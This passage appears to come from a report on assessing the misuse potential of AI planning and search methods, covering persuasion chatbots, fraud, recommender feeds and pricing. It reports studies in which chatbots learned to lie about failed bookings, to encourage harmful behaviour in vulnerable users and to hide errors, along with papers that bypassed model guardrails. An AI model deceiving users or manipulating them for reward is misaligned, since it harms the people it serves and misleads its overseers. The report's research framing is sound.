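Joseph and colleagues' explanation is reasonable but does not fit their answer of "N/A", which on the NeurIPS form means that the work has no effect on society. They explain that the work has the same effects as other advances in the field, which could be considerable.

Liu and Beam's (2025) impact statement in *Doubly Robust Monte Carlo Tree Search* is longer but not much more specific. They mention possible uses in robotics and resource management, warn of bias, and acknowledge that people could misuse better decision-making "in ethically questionable contexts". These remarks would suit almost any paper on AI planning. The most informative detail is among the benefits. They note that their method performs well with smaller models and could therefore save energy, but they do not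 mention that it could also make good planning cheaper for a fraudster.

In the broader impacts discussion of *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) warn of "strategic manipulation or multi-step malicious behavior" and recommend external verification, human oversight and safeguards on use. They trained language models to write out a plan and check each step against formal rules, with feedback from a separate checking program. The share of valid plans from one small model rose from 28% to 94% on block-stacking puzzles and from 11% to 79% on delivery puzzles.

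Their warning is more specific than Liu and Beam's, but the path to harm is probably longer, because the puzzles have exact rules that a program can check and customers' behavior doesn't follow such rules. Two of the recommended measures are also better suited to accidents than to misuse. External verification confirms that a plan will work, which is useful to a manipulator too, and human oversight does not protect anyone if the person overseeing the system is committing the fraud.

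The clearest statement of misuse concerns GDP-Zero, a tree-search planner for chatbots that its developers tested on persuading people to donate to charity. They acknowledge that people could also use it for scamming, because it is "fundamentally goal-agnostic". But they suggest no countermeasure for scams beyond saying that they do not condone unlawful or immoral uses.

### How often recognition leads to action

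This gap between naming a danger and acting on it is common in security research, where a larger sample exists. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) audits papers that present AI agents for breaking into computer systems. The 2026 revision covers 54 papers published from 2023 to 2026, 35 found through a database search and 19 among works citing two early papers in the field. Happe coded every paper on eleven points, two language models coded them again as a check, and both researchers reviewed the disagreements.

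In 57% of the papers, the authors recognised that their work was dual use. Only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the code or giving defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. If general security advice is counted, 31% offered defenders some help. But 91% described precautions that protected the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated environment. Nine papers described deliberately bypassing a language model's safety guardrails, and none of them mentioned telling the model's provider. Only four papers explicitly weighed the harms against the benefits and stated a decision.

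The audit covers what authors wrote, which may differ from what they did. A team that privately reported a bypass but left this out of its paper would appear not to have reported it. The sample also contains no general search algorithms. An agent that breaks into computers has an obvious path to harm, yet 43% of these papers did not mention dual use. The share is probably higher among papers on planning or optimisation, where the path to harm is harder to see.

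Happe and Cito note that machine-learning researchers have similarly audited NeurIPS's broader-impact statements. The current checklist gives auditors less text to examine, because NeurIPS asks for justifications of only one or two sentences.

Most of the 54 papers were published before security conferences tightened their rules. By 2026, six of these conferences had ethics requirements and could reject papers that did not meet them. USENIX Security, one of the six, requires authors to list their mitigations or, if they have none, the remaining risks. Machine-learning conferences could usefully adopt this rule for papers with a direct path to harm, because a stock sentence could not satisfy it.

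### A test for a direct path

For present purposes, an algorithm has a direct path to harm if a competent developer could use its improvement in a harmful interactive system through ordinary engineering, without further research. Four questions help to establish this:

1. Can the method choose among the actions of an interactive system, such as messages, offers, posts or prices?
2. Could an operator substitute a harmful objective and leave the method unchanged?
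3. Do the other necessary parts exist, including a policy, a way to predict responses and a measurable score?
4. Would the improvement ease a limit that such an operator faces now, such as cost or delay?

If all four answers are "yes", the algorithm needs a misuse assessment. A "no" that a few weeks of programming could change should count as a "yes", and so should a "not sure", because finding out is part of the assessment. If only further research could change a "no", a sentence naming what is missing can replace the full assessment.

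Liu and Beam's method is a good case to try, because their own statement leaves the matter open. Liu and Beam combine the average score that ordinary Monte Carlo tree search keeps for each position with a second estimate:

V = β × V(MCTS) + (1 − β) × V(DR)

V(MCTS) is the ordinary average, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets its weight. V(DR), the "doubly robust" estimate, starts from a predicted value and corrects it with the simulated results, giving more weight to actions that the policy under evaluation would choose more often. It is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right.

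In tic-tac-toe with 100 simulations per move, the new method won 88% of games against ordinary tree search and lost 10%. Liu and Beam also tested it in a simulated household, where language models proposed the actions and predicted their results. On tasks with unfamiliar objects, the new method succeeded 44.1% of the time, compared with 23.5% for ordinary tree search.

| Question | Liu and Beam's tree search | Joseph and colleagues' exploration method |
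|---|---|---|
| Can it choose an interactive system's actions? | Yes. A language model proposes the actions, and it could propose replies instead. | Not yet shown. The tests used mazes and simulated physical tasks. |
| Could an operator substitute a harmful objective? | Yes. A completed payment could replace a completed household task. | No. The objective is the invention, although an operator could add a second one. |
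| Do the other parts exist? | Yes. Chatbots such as GDP-Zero already plan with a simulated listener. | Not established. It needs a learned model of people whose uncertainty is informative. |
| Would it ease a current limit? | Probably. GDP-Zero needed about 35 seconds of simulation per reply. | Unknown. |

Liu and Beam's method therefore needs an assessment, although the last answer is the least certain. On the simplest household tasks with the larger language model, the method took 15% less time than ordinary tree search and succeeded more often. On the hardest tasks, it doubled the success rate but processed 19% more input. It reduces only the noise in the search's estimates, so it cannot correct a language model's errors about how people behave. An assessor should start by comparing the method with ordinary tree search on a persuasion task, using the same amount of computation for both.

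Joseph and colleagues' method currently has no direct path to misuse. Somebody could eventually use it to make a chatbot try unusual messages on customers and learn from their reactions, but they would first have to show that it works in conversation. Describing that missing step would help readers more than answering "N/A", though that answer is understandable. A later paper that showed the method working in conversation would need its own assessment.

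When a direct path does exist, the statement should cover what the method changes, how someone could misuse it, what the experiments leave open and what the authors have done about the risk. This can take less space than Liu and Beam's statement does. For a method like theirs, it could read:

This method helps a tree search choose better actions from the same number of simulations. It works with any objective, so a fraudster could use it to plan deceptive messages. This would require a language model, a way to predict the target's replies and a measure of success, such as completed payments, all of which are available. The experiments cover only a board game and a simulated household, so they do not show whether the improvement extends to conversations with people. The accompanying code contains no user simulator or persuasion examples. Developers who adapt the method to conversation should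 first check whether it produces more deceptive messages than ordinary tree search.

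## Tracing misuse in conversation: persuasion, sales and fraud

A fraudster could use a better tree search to plan deceptive messages. To judge how serious that risk is, an assessor needs to know how much search helps a chatbot change what people believe or do. Only a few experiments have measured this directly. Many more have measured how persuasive chatbots are without search, or what happens when developers train them to win approval, sales or votes. These results show the abilities a better search could build on, but an assessor should not count them all as effects of search.

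### Tree search in a charity appeal

Yu, Chen and Yu (2023) acknowledged that people could use their planner, GDP-Zero, for scams. In *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, they prompted a single language model, the 2023 version of ChatGPT, to propose the next move, simulate the listener, write the chatbot's messages and estimate the chance of a donation. They did not train any model. They took their task from PersuasionForGood, a set of 300 conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to give money to Save the Children.

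Each move is a general type of message, such as proposing a donation. In each simulation, the program uses the PUCT rule to follow promising moves until it reaches a point it has not yet explored. It then samples the model several times for the next move and uses the frequency of each move as its probability. To score that point, it adds the question "Would you like to make a donation?" and samples the simulated listener's answer several times. After the last simulation, the program picks the most-visited move and sends the highest-scoring message of that type.

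GDP-Zero depends less on any single simulated response than an ordinary tree search does. An ordinary search stores one exact response at each branch, so an unlikely response distorts everything the program plans after it. GDP-Zero stores only the sequence of moves. When it returns to a branch, it can write new messages and responses, up to a set number of versions, so the average for a move covers several possible reactions. When Yu and colleagues tested the system's parts separately, this feature contributed most to persuasiveness. A better algorithm can therefore get more out of a mediocre user simulator.

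For their main test, the researchers took 154 turns from 20 of the existing conversations and generated two replies to each, one with planning and one without. ChatGPT then judged which reply was more persuasive. If it chose the planned reply 50% of the time, planning made no difference.

| Simulations | Run time | Planned reply preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 seconds | 50.65% |
| 10 | 36 seconds | 50.86% |
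| 20 | 75 seconds | 53.24% |
| 50 | 740 seconds | 59.32% |

A twentyfold speed-up would cut the strongest setting from 740 seconds to 37, about as long as ten simulations took originally. Even if a paper reported only faster search, that speed-up could therefore take a planner from almost no benefit to winning 59% of comparisons in the same waiting time.

The speed-up needed may be smaller than that. With 10 or 20 simulations, each took about 3.7 seconds, so 50 should take about 185 seconds. Something else must account for the rest of the 740 seconds, and without it a fivefold speed-up would be enough. An assessor should count calls to the language model as well as measure time, because run time also depends on the hardware and the provider. When Yu and colleagues gave untried moves a higher starting score, their system won 57.79% of comparisons with ten simulations, still in 36 seconds.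 That figure varied by about three points between runs, but it suggests that an operator could get much of the benefit through tuning, without a faster algorithm.

A newer planner, from *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), does better in less time. It simulates whole conversations and gradually shifts the chatbot towards the moves in the best one found so far. Each update raises the weight of a move in that conversation by α(1 − P), where P is the move's probability and α is the step size. Unlikely moves that worked therefore gain the most, so the method is better suited than beam search to finding rare but effective replies.

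On the donation task, the new method's replies won 68.61% of comparisons with ChatGPT without planning and took 239 seconds. GDP-Zero, which Wang and colleagues reran with 50 simulations, won 58.66% and took 636 seconds. A deeper version of the new method won 77.49% but took 1,039 seconds.

Language models judged all these comparisons. Yu and colleagues warn that ChatGPT may prefer its own writing and may have no firm criteria for what is persuasive. When the planner uses a language model to predict donations, the search may also find replies that appeal to language models more than to people.

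Wang and colleagues' bargaining test also shows why the choice of score matters. Their program played the buyer against a simulated seller and reached a deal every time. Even a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters nearly always reached one, probably because the simulated sellers agreed so readily. With the main model, deeper search reached deals in an average of 2.61 turns, compared with 3.11 for shallower search, but at a worse price. The buyer got 52% of the way from the seller's target price to its own, compared with 64% for shallower search. Wang and colleagues describe a reward of 1 for a successful conversation, minus 0.001 for each turn, which would favour quick deals over good ones. This might explain the worse price, but deeper search did not worsen the price with every language model they tried.

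### Did planning make the chatbot more manipulative?

Yu and colleagues also had crowdworkers talk to the chatbots and rate them from 1 to 5. The crowdworkers rated the planned version as more convincing than unplanned ChatGPT (4.38 against 4.10), with stronger arguments (4.28 against 3.91), and as less manipulative (2.29 against 2.96). They also put their chance of donating slightly higher (0.79 against 0.73), but that difference was not statistically significant.

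The manipulation ratings suggest that more planning does not always make a chatbot pushier. Perhaps the simulated listeners reacted badly to pressure and the search learned to avoid it. A search optimised for donations can favour a respectful approach if that approach raises more money.

However, the result is less reassuring than it looks. With about 40 ratings for each version, the difference of 0.67 points has a margin of error of roughly 0.6. The ratings also record only what people noticed, and people are poor at noticing false claims. In later experiments on political persuasion, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that it had lied. A customer who believed the telephone company's false warning might well rate the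 chatbot as helpful. The crowdworkers also heard appeals for a real charity, so their ratings cannot show how the same planner would behave if its score rewarded payments to a fraudster.

### Choosing the most persuasive draft

The strongest evidence about using search on real people comes from a simpler method, best-of-n sampling. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a policy statement before and after the conversation. In some conversations, the model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and a reward model chose the one to send.

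The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes in opinion. It scored each draft based on the conversation so far. The system therefore did not need to simulate the participant's next message, a step that takes up a large part of the computation in tree search.

Using a reward model to select among drafts added 2.32 percentage points to the change in opinion for open models, whose parameters anyone can download. A small Llama model with 8 billion parameters went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For the frontier models of the time, selection added only about 0.6 points on average. The researchers suggest that the frontier models' drafts were more alike, so the reward model had less to choose from. These figures may understate the potential effect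 of selection, because the reward model chose only among drafts written under the same instructions.

This pattern is worrying because the gain was largest for models that an operator can run privately, without a provider who might notice misuse or refuse service. An assessor who tests a new search method only on a frontier model could conclude that it hardly affects persuasion and miss a larger effect on the models fraudsters are more likely to use.

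Hackenburg and colleagues also trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this added a statistically insignificant 0.26 points. Training a chatbot on successful conversations does not automatically give it the advantage that selection provides.

### What happened to accuracy

Selection also made the open models less truthful. The share of their claims rated accurate in fact-checking fell by 2.22 points. Imitation training hardly changed persuasion but raised that share by 4.89 points.

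Methods that don't use search had larger effects on accuracy. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and 29.7% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

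The false claims may be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. More persuasive models made more checkable claims in each conversation, and their errors increased too. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The earlier best-of-n arithmetic showed a similar side effect on accuracy.

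For political arguments, then, an honest operator could probably penalise false claims without losing much persuasive effect. The telephone company's false warning, by contrast, keeps customers only if they believe it. Fraud also depends on false beliefs, so an assessor should not assume that the political result applies to fraud.

### Persuasion without search

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show how capable the underlying models have become. The researchers used instructions to make the models persuasive, so the results measure a baseline that search could improve on, not the effect of search. The AI competed against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and prepared in advance. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI also beat professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

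In another experiment, each participant could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the same charity as in the GDP-Zero tests. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. GDP-Zero's 59% win rate was against a much weaker chatbot. An assessor who wants to know what planning adds should therefore compare a system that plans with a current model that has good instructions.

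Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It sent 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to send 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only matched debaters who had since received coaching. A planner that needs 37 seconds for each reply would still be quicker than a debater, so people would hardly notice the delay in a text chat. However, the experiment limited length and speed together, so it does not show whether long messages would keep their advantage if they arrived more slowly.

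The effects also faded. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey, the AI's effect on political attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after about ten months. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations after four and a half months. The fading matters for politics and for charities that want regular gifts, but much less for fraud, because a bank transfer takes a moment and the target may not be able to reverse it after realising what has happened.

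### Covert persuasion and the need for an opening

These experiments put people into a conversation about the subject. In everyday use, a chatbot instructed to change someone's mind must first find a reason to raise the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in this setting with 3,160 people who used a general-purpose chatbot for everyday tasks. For some participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into the conversation.

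After eight weeks, support for a payment of $1,500 a month had moved an estimated 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero, although a broader measure showed a small effect. A single open conversation about the policy moved support by 21 points.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never saw the subject come up. When it did, the relevant sentences totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 words of argument in the open conversation. People who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded. People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

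Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, without using search or training it for persuasion, and they acknowledge that a determined company could do more. A planner might choose better moments or build an argument over several weeks, but it could not make people talk about economics. This lack of openings is a good reason not to expect a faster search algorithm alone to help much with covert political persuasion.

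Sales and fraud are different because the conversation is often already about the decision the operator wants to influence. The telephone company's customer raises the subject of cancellation herself, and a fraudster posing as a bank can bring up a payment in the first message. The open conversation is therefore a closer comparison for sales and fraud, although changing someone's opinion about basic income is still very different from getting them to hand over money.

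### When search becomes training

GDP-Zero searches during use. *Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) instead used search to train a chatbot for motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. At each turn, the program generated several replies and simulated five further steps of conversation with a virtual patient. GPT-3.5, which also played the patients, scored the results with two questionnaires. The researchers then trained a Llama model to prefer the reply with the best outcome over the one with the worst.

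The untrained model scored 3.45 on average. The best version trained without look-ahead reached 3.78, and the best with five steps of look-ahead reached 3.98. The difference between the two trained versions was not statistically significant overall, but it was for the questionnaire about the patient's relationship with the therapist, which includes statements such as "The therapist made me feel close to it." Feeling close to a therapist can help someone give up smoking, but romance scammers also try to create that feeling in their victims.

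The delay that limits GDP-Zero would not protect users of a chatbot trained in this way. But Baruch and colleagues tested the method only on simulated patients, and their results do not show whether looking further ahead was worth the extra computation.

### Training for sales and votes

Simple selection during training can make a model more deceptive even when nobody asks it to deceive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches and election messages, two for each product or candidate. An audience of 20 simulated customers or voters chose between the two messages. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In one version of the training, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

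The instructions told the models to stay truthful. After training, the models nevertheless made more misleading claims, as these results for text feedback show.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate over the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.93 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.87 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
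| Elections, Qwen | 3.04 points | 5.70% | 7.23% |

In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A company might easily overlook a claim like that, and customers might well act on it.

The increases are smaller than El and Zou's summary may suggest. The summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The sales figure measures an advantage in direct comparisons between messages, and the rise in deception is relative to a low starting rate. For Llama's sales pitches, the rise amounts to about three more misleading messages per thousand. At that rate, a company that sends a million pitches would still send about 3,000 more misleading ones.

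El and Zou checked part of the result with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, so training on simulated customers had some effect on real people. Deception can also increase with almost no commercial benefit, as it did with Qwen, so a company that watches only its sales would have little reason to investigate.

Choosing the better of two messages is very weak selection, which by the earlier formula raises the score by an average of only 0.56 standard deviations. El and Zou did not test stronger selection, which could reasonably be expected to produce more misleading messages. The increase is not inevitable, however, because Llama's false claims became less common after training in a separate test with social media posts.

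### Training for users' approval

Optimizing for user approval can also be dangerous. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one test, the chatbot tried to book travel but received an error message that the user could not see. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

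In another test, simulated users discussed problems such as drug use with the chatbot. Only 2% of them were vulnerable, meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage that behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored about the same as before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. An honest operator who looked at average results could therefore miss serious harm to a few people.

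The researchers tried to prevent this by using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the travel test, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began discouraging users from booking at all, which was harder to detect and still let it avoid reporting an error.

Williams and colleagues expect stronger optimisation methods, especially those that explore more options, to make manipulation more effective. But when they trained over as many as ten steps, they found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training. A paper showing how to make such training stable would be a clear candidate for a misuse assessment, even if it reported results only in games.

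### Evidence on fraud

Evidence is much thinner on fraud than on persuasion. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) examines romance-baiting, in which scammers build a relationship with the victim before steering them to a fraudulent investment platform. These scams take a lot of labour. Trafficked or coerced workers in scam compounds may each handle dozens of conversations at once.

The researchers ran a seven-day trial in which 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners. The participants believed both were people, but one was a language model set up to imitate human texting. This design can show whether a model could gain trust in place of scammers, but not what search adds, because that would require comparing the same model with and without search.

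Search probably suits some frauds better than others. In a romance-baiting scam, the payment may come weeks after the first message, and a planner can simulate only a few exchanges ahead. The scammer would have to score messages by an intermediate measure such as trust, which may be a poor guide to who eventually pays. A scammer posing as a bank can ask for a transfer within a single conversation, and so soon has a result to score. An assessor should therefore specify which type of fraud a new algorithm might help with.

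### Following one advance to three operators

Suppose a new paper makes tree search 20 times faster and changes nothing else. The consequences depend on what currently limits each operator.

The fraudster posing as a bank could plan each message in under a minute, and a small open model might be enough. But he needs a simulator that predicts how wary strangers react, and he has few conversations to build one from. The charity experiments suggest a plausible path to misuse, but they do not show how much more money he would get.

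The profit-seeking telephone company can make better predictions from its own records, which show what staff said to customers and which customers stayed. If it has as many recorded conversations as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model, it could train its own and use it to choose among drafts without simulating anyone. Faster tree search might therefore add little. A paper that helped the company train an accurate reward model from fewer or messier records could be more useful to it, and so pose a greater risk to its customers.

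The honest company might install the faster search as a routine upgrade and let the chatbot run 50 simulations instead of 10. The search would then optimize harder for the company's proxy objective. If the chatbot frightened only the 2% of customers most easily alarmed, a manager who read 30 randomly chosen conversations would have a better than even chance of missing them all.

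## Tracing misuse in feeds, markets and games

A chatbot usually has one conversation to change a customer's mind, while a feed reaches the same person several times a day for years, and its operator records how she responds each time. A planning algorithm can use that time to change what she wants and exploit the change later. In markets and games, rivals also learn and respond, so much of a system's success depends on how well it predicts them.

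### Planning across sessions

A recommender system is the program that decides what a feed shows. Suppose it picks one video for a user in each of two sessions. She has a 50% chance of clicking on a cooking video and a 30% chance of clicking on an angry political one. Seeing the political video makes her more interested in the subject, so her chance of clicking on another in the next session rises to 80%. Cooking videos don't change her interests.

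| First session | Second session | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Cooking | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 |
| Cooking | Political | 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80 |
| Political | Cooking | 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80 |
| Political | Political | 0.30 + 0.80 = 1.10 |

A recommender that ranks for the next click shows cooking both times, because 0.50 is more than 0.30. One that plans over both sessions starts with the political video, giving up 0.20 clicks in the first session to gain 0.30 in the second. Planners usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Here, starting with the political video is better if 0.30 + 0.80γ > 0.50 + 0.50γ, or γ > 2/3. The score counts only clicks, but the user clicks more once her interests have changed.

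A recommender that ranks for the next click can also change people. If a friend sends a user a political video and she becomes interested in the topic, the recommender will detect that interest and show her more political videos. But it cannot plan such a change, because it cannot choose a worse result today to get a better one next week.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call the planned version user tampering. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations could not affect users' preferences. An assessor with a user simulator can apply this definition by training the system again on simulated users whose preferences never change and comparing the two systems' recommendations.

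In their own simulation, a recommender chose 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Posts from the opposing side made users more partisan, an effect that some studies of social media have found. The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates the total reward to expect from each action in each situation. With left-leaning users, it learned to use roughly the first quarter of the posts to find out their views. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and after that it showed left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-leaning users.

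Showing the strong-left user a right-wing post loses the recommender 0.3 expected clicks. If 20 more posts follow, the recommender can make up the loss by raising her chance of clicking on each of them by 1.5 percentage points. If only one follows, it would have to raise that chance by 30 points. The further ahead a recommender plans, the smaller the change in a person needed to make up for the lost clicks.

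Tampering brought the recommender little more reward than a crude alternative, which recommended the first ten posts at random and then stuck with the best-performing source. The recommender still learned to tamper every time the researchers repeated the training.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) also compared planning to next-step ranking on simulated users. It used three measures to value the items users chose: the users' preferences at the time, their preferences at the start, and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed.

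| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-step ranking | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term planning with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planner produced the most engagement, with items that users would originally have considered worthless. Next-step ranking moved preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty largely solved the problem, though it reduced the planner's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, but a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree.

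The penalty also needs a model of how preferences change. When Carroll and colleagues trained that model on records of past behaviour, it still ranked the recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the combined score of a planner trained without the penalty, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that real feeds may differ.

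### Evidence from real feeds

Recent field experiments show that ordinary feeds can change people's opinions, but they do not show that these changes resulted from planning by a feed's algorithm. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed made views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. It had no detectable effect on party loyalty or hostility between parties.

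Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. People had started following conservative activists the algorithm promoted, and they kept following them after it was switched off. A test that removes an algorithm and finds no change could therefore miss an effect that has already happened.

Someone who controls a feed's ranking can also use it deliberately to influence users. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a week-long experiment on X, in which a browser extension moved posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or partisan hostility up or down people's feeds. According to Northeastern University, participants who saw more of these posts felt about 2 points colder towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw fewer felt about 2 points warmer. The effect is small,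 but participants could not notice the reordering.

Users have some power to change what a feed shows them. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) created TikTok accounts with identical histories, then made them behave differently. They ran five experiments each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. Skipping videos reduced the amount of unwanted content, and pressing "Not Interested" usually reduced it more, but TikTok puts that button in a menu that many people may never open. When accounts started watching the topic again, it often came to dominate their feeds, though this happened less often with betting. Ranking videos by the predicted next click would produce this pattern without any planning. Copying accounts is a useful method because it isolates the effect of a single signal on a feed whose code outsiders cannot see.

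*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how a user could get a feed that maximises viewing time to show her useful videos. She decides sensibly whether to start watching a video but impulsively how long to continue. Suppose tempting videos hold her for ten minutes on average and useful ones for four. The feed will recommend the useful videos only if she refuses more than 60% of the tempting ones, since 40% of ten minutes is four minutes. Refusing means giving up some enjoyment now, so it is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. A button that lets her signal disinterest with a little effort considerably reduces how far ahead she must look.

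Feeds can also learn from temporary changes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment with a temporary campaign intended to do social good. The recommender learned from what users did during the campaign, and the platform remained more engaging after it ended. An honest operator could cause a lasting change this way without seeing it in the campaign's own results.

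Regulators have begun to object to the score that feeds are built to maximize. In November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to assess how its feed leads people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, including videos about weight loss and mental health. The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time to recommend content, as Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", and the Commission has not yet made a final decision.

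### Do feeds look far enough ahead?

Most deployed feeds look only a short way ahead, which is a serious reason not to treat the simulations as a forecast. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes next-step ranking as the traditional approach and reinforcement learning at this scale as rare. The feed code that X released in January 2026 scores posts using a person's history and the predicted probabilities of their actions, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

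Ben Ayed and colleagues' own system, built at Pinterest, plans ahead, but only within a session. With its discount factor of 0.75, a reward ten videos later counts about 6% as much as an immediate one. In the earlier example of the strong-left user, this discount would raise the necessary change from 1.5 percentage points to about 10. The simulator also keeps the user's profile of underlying interests fixed during the session, so the planner can learn that one video puts people in the mood for another, but it cannot represent a lasting change of interests.

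The live test on 40 million users shows why companies would want to plan further ahead. The number of videos watched for at least ten seconds was 15.81% higher than with next-step ranking. The number of saved videos, which the system was trained to increase, was only 3.69% higher. Ben Ayed and colleagues did not measure whether users' preferences had changed. They built the simulator from the company's existing ranking model and estimate that others could develop a similar system in weeks. A large platform could therefore start using a better planning algorithm with only ordinary engineering work.

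Some feeds already use longer horizons. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that the Chinese video company Kuaishou used reinforcement learning to increase the long-term value of relationships between viewers and creators. Revenue on a live-streaming feed rose by 38.64%. Weekly retention on a short-video feed rose by 0.021%, which the company considers highly significant at its size. Judging by these figures, planning may be much better at getting money from existing relationships than at keeping people on the platform.

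A system can also optimise for long-term results without planning a sequence. In *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), Pinterest's engineers trained a ranking model to predict whether people would return to a post within seven days. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on such return visits rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. If certain posts form habits, such a model could learn to favour them one at a time. A company that tests several versions of its feed for months and keeps the one with the best retention is also searching over long-term effects, even if each version ranks only for the next click.

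The objection is therefore right about the present evidence, since nobody has shown that a deployed feed selects content to shift users' preferences for a later gain. But better learning algorithms would extend the short planning horizon that limits feeds today. For feeds, an assessor should ask how far ahead the new method can plan reliably, whether its simulator lets users' interests change, and how long the operator waits before measuring success.

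### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

Sellers collude when they keep prices high together instead of undercutting one another. Cartels normally do this by agreement, but *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs can collude without making an agreement, exchanging messages or being told to cooperate.

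Their main simulation had two sellers with similar products that cost 1 to make. In each round, both programs chose one of 15 prices, knowing only the prices from the round before. More buyers chose the cheaper product, and some bought neither. If the sellers compete, each charges about 1.47 and earns 0.223 per round. If they maximise their joint profit, each charges about 1.92 and earns 0.337. Calvano and colleagues placed the programs' results between these two points:

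Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (joint maximum profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means full competition and a Δ of 1 means a perfect cartel. The programs typically reached values between 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.85, each seller earns about 0.320.

The programs used Q-learning, like the political recommender. After charging price p in situation s, a program updates its estimate for that choice:

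new Q(s,p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s,p) + α × [profit + δ × max Q(s′,p′)]

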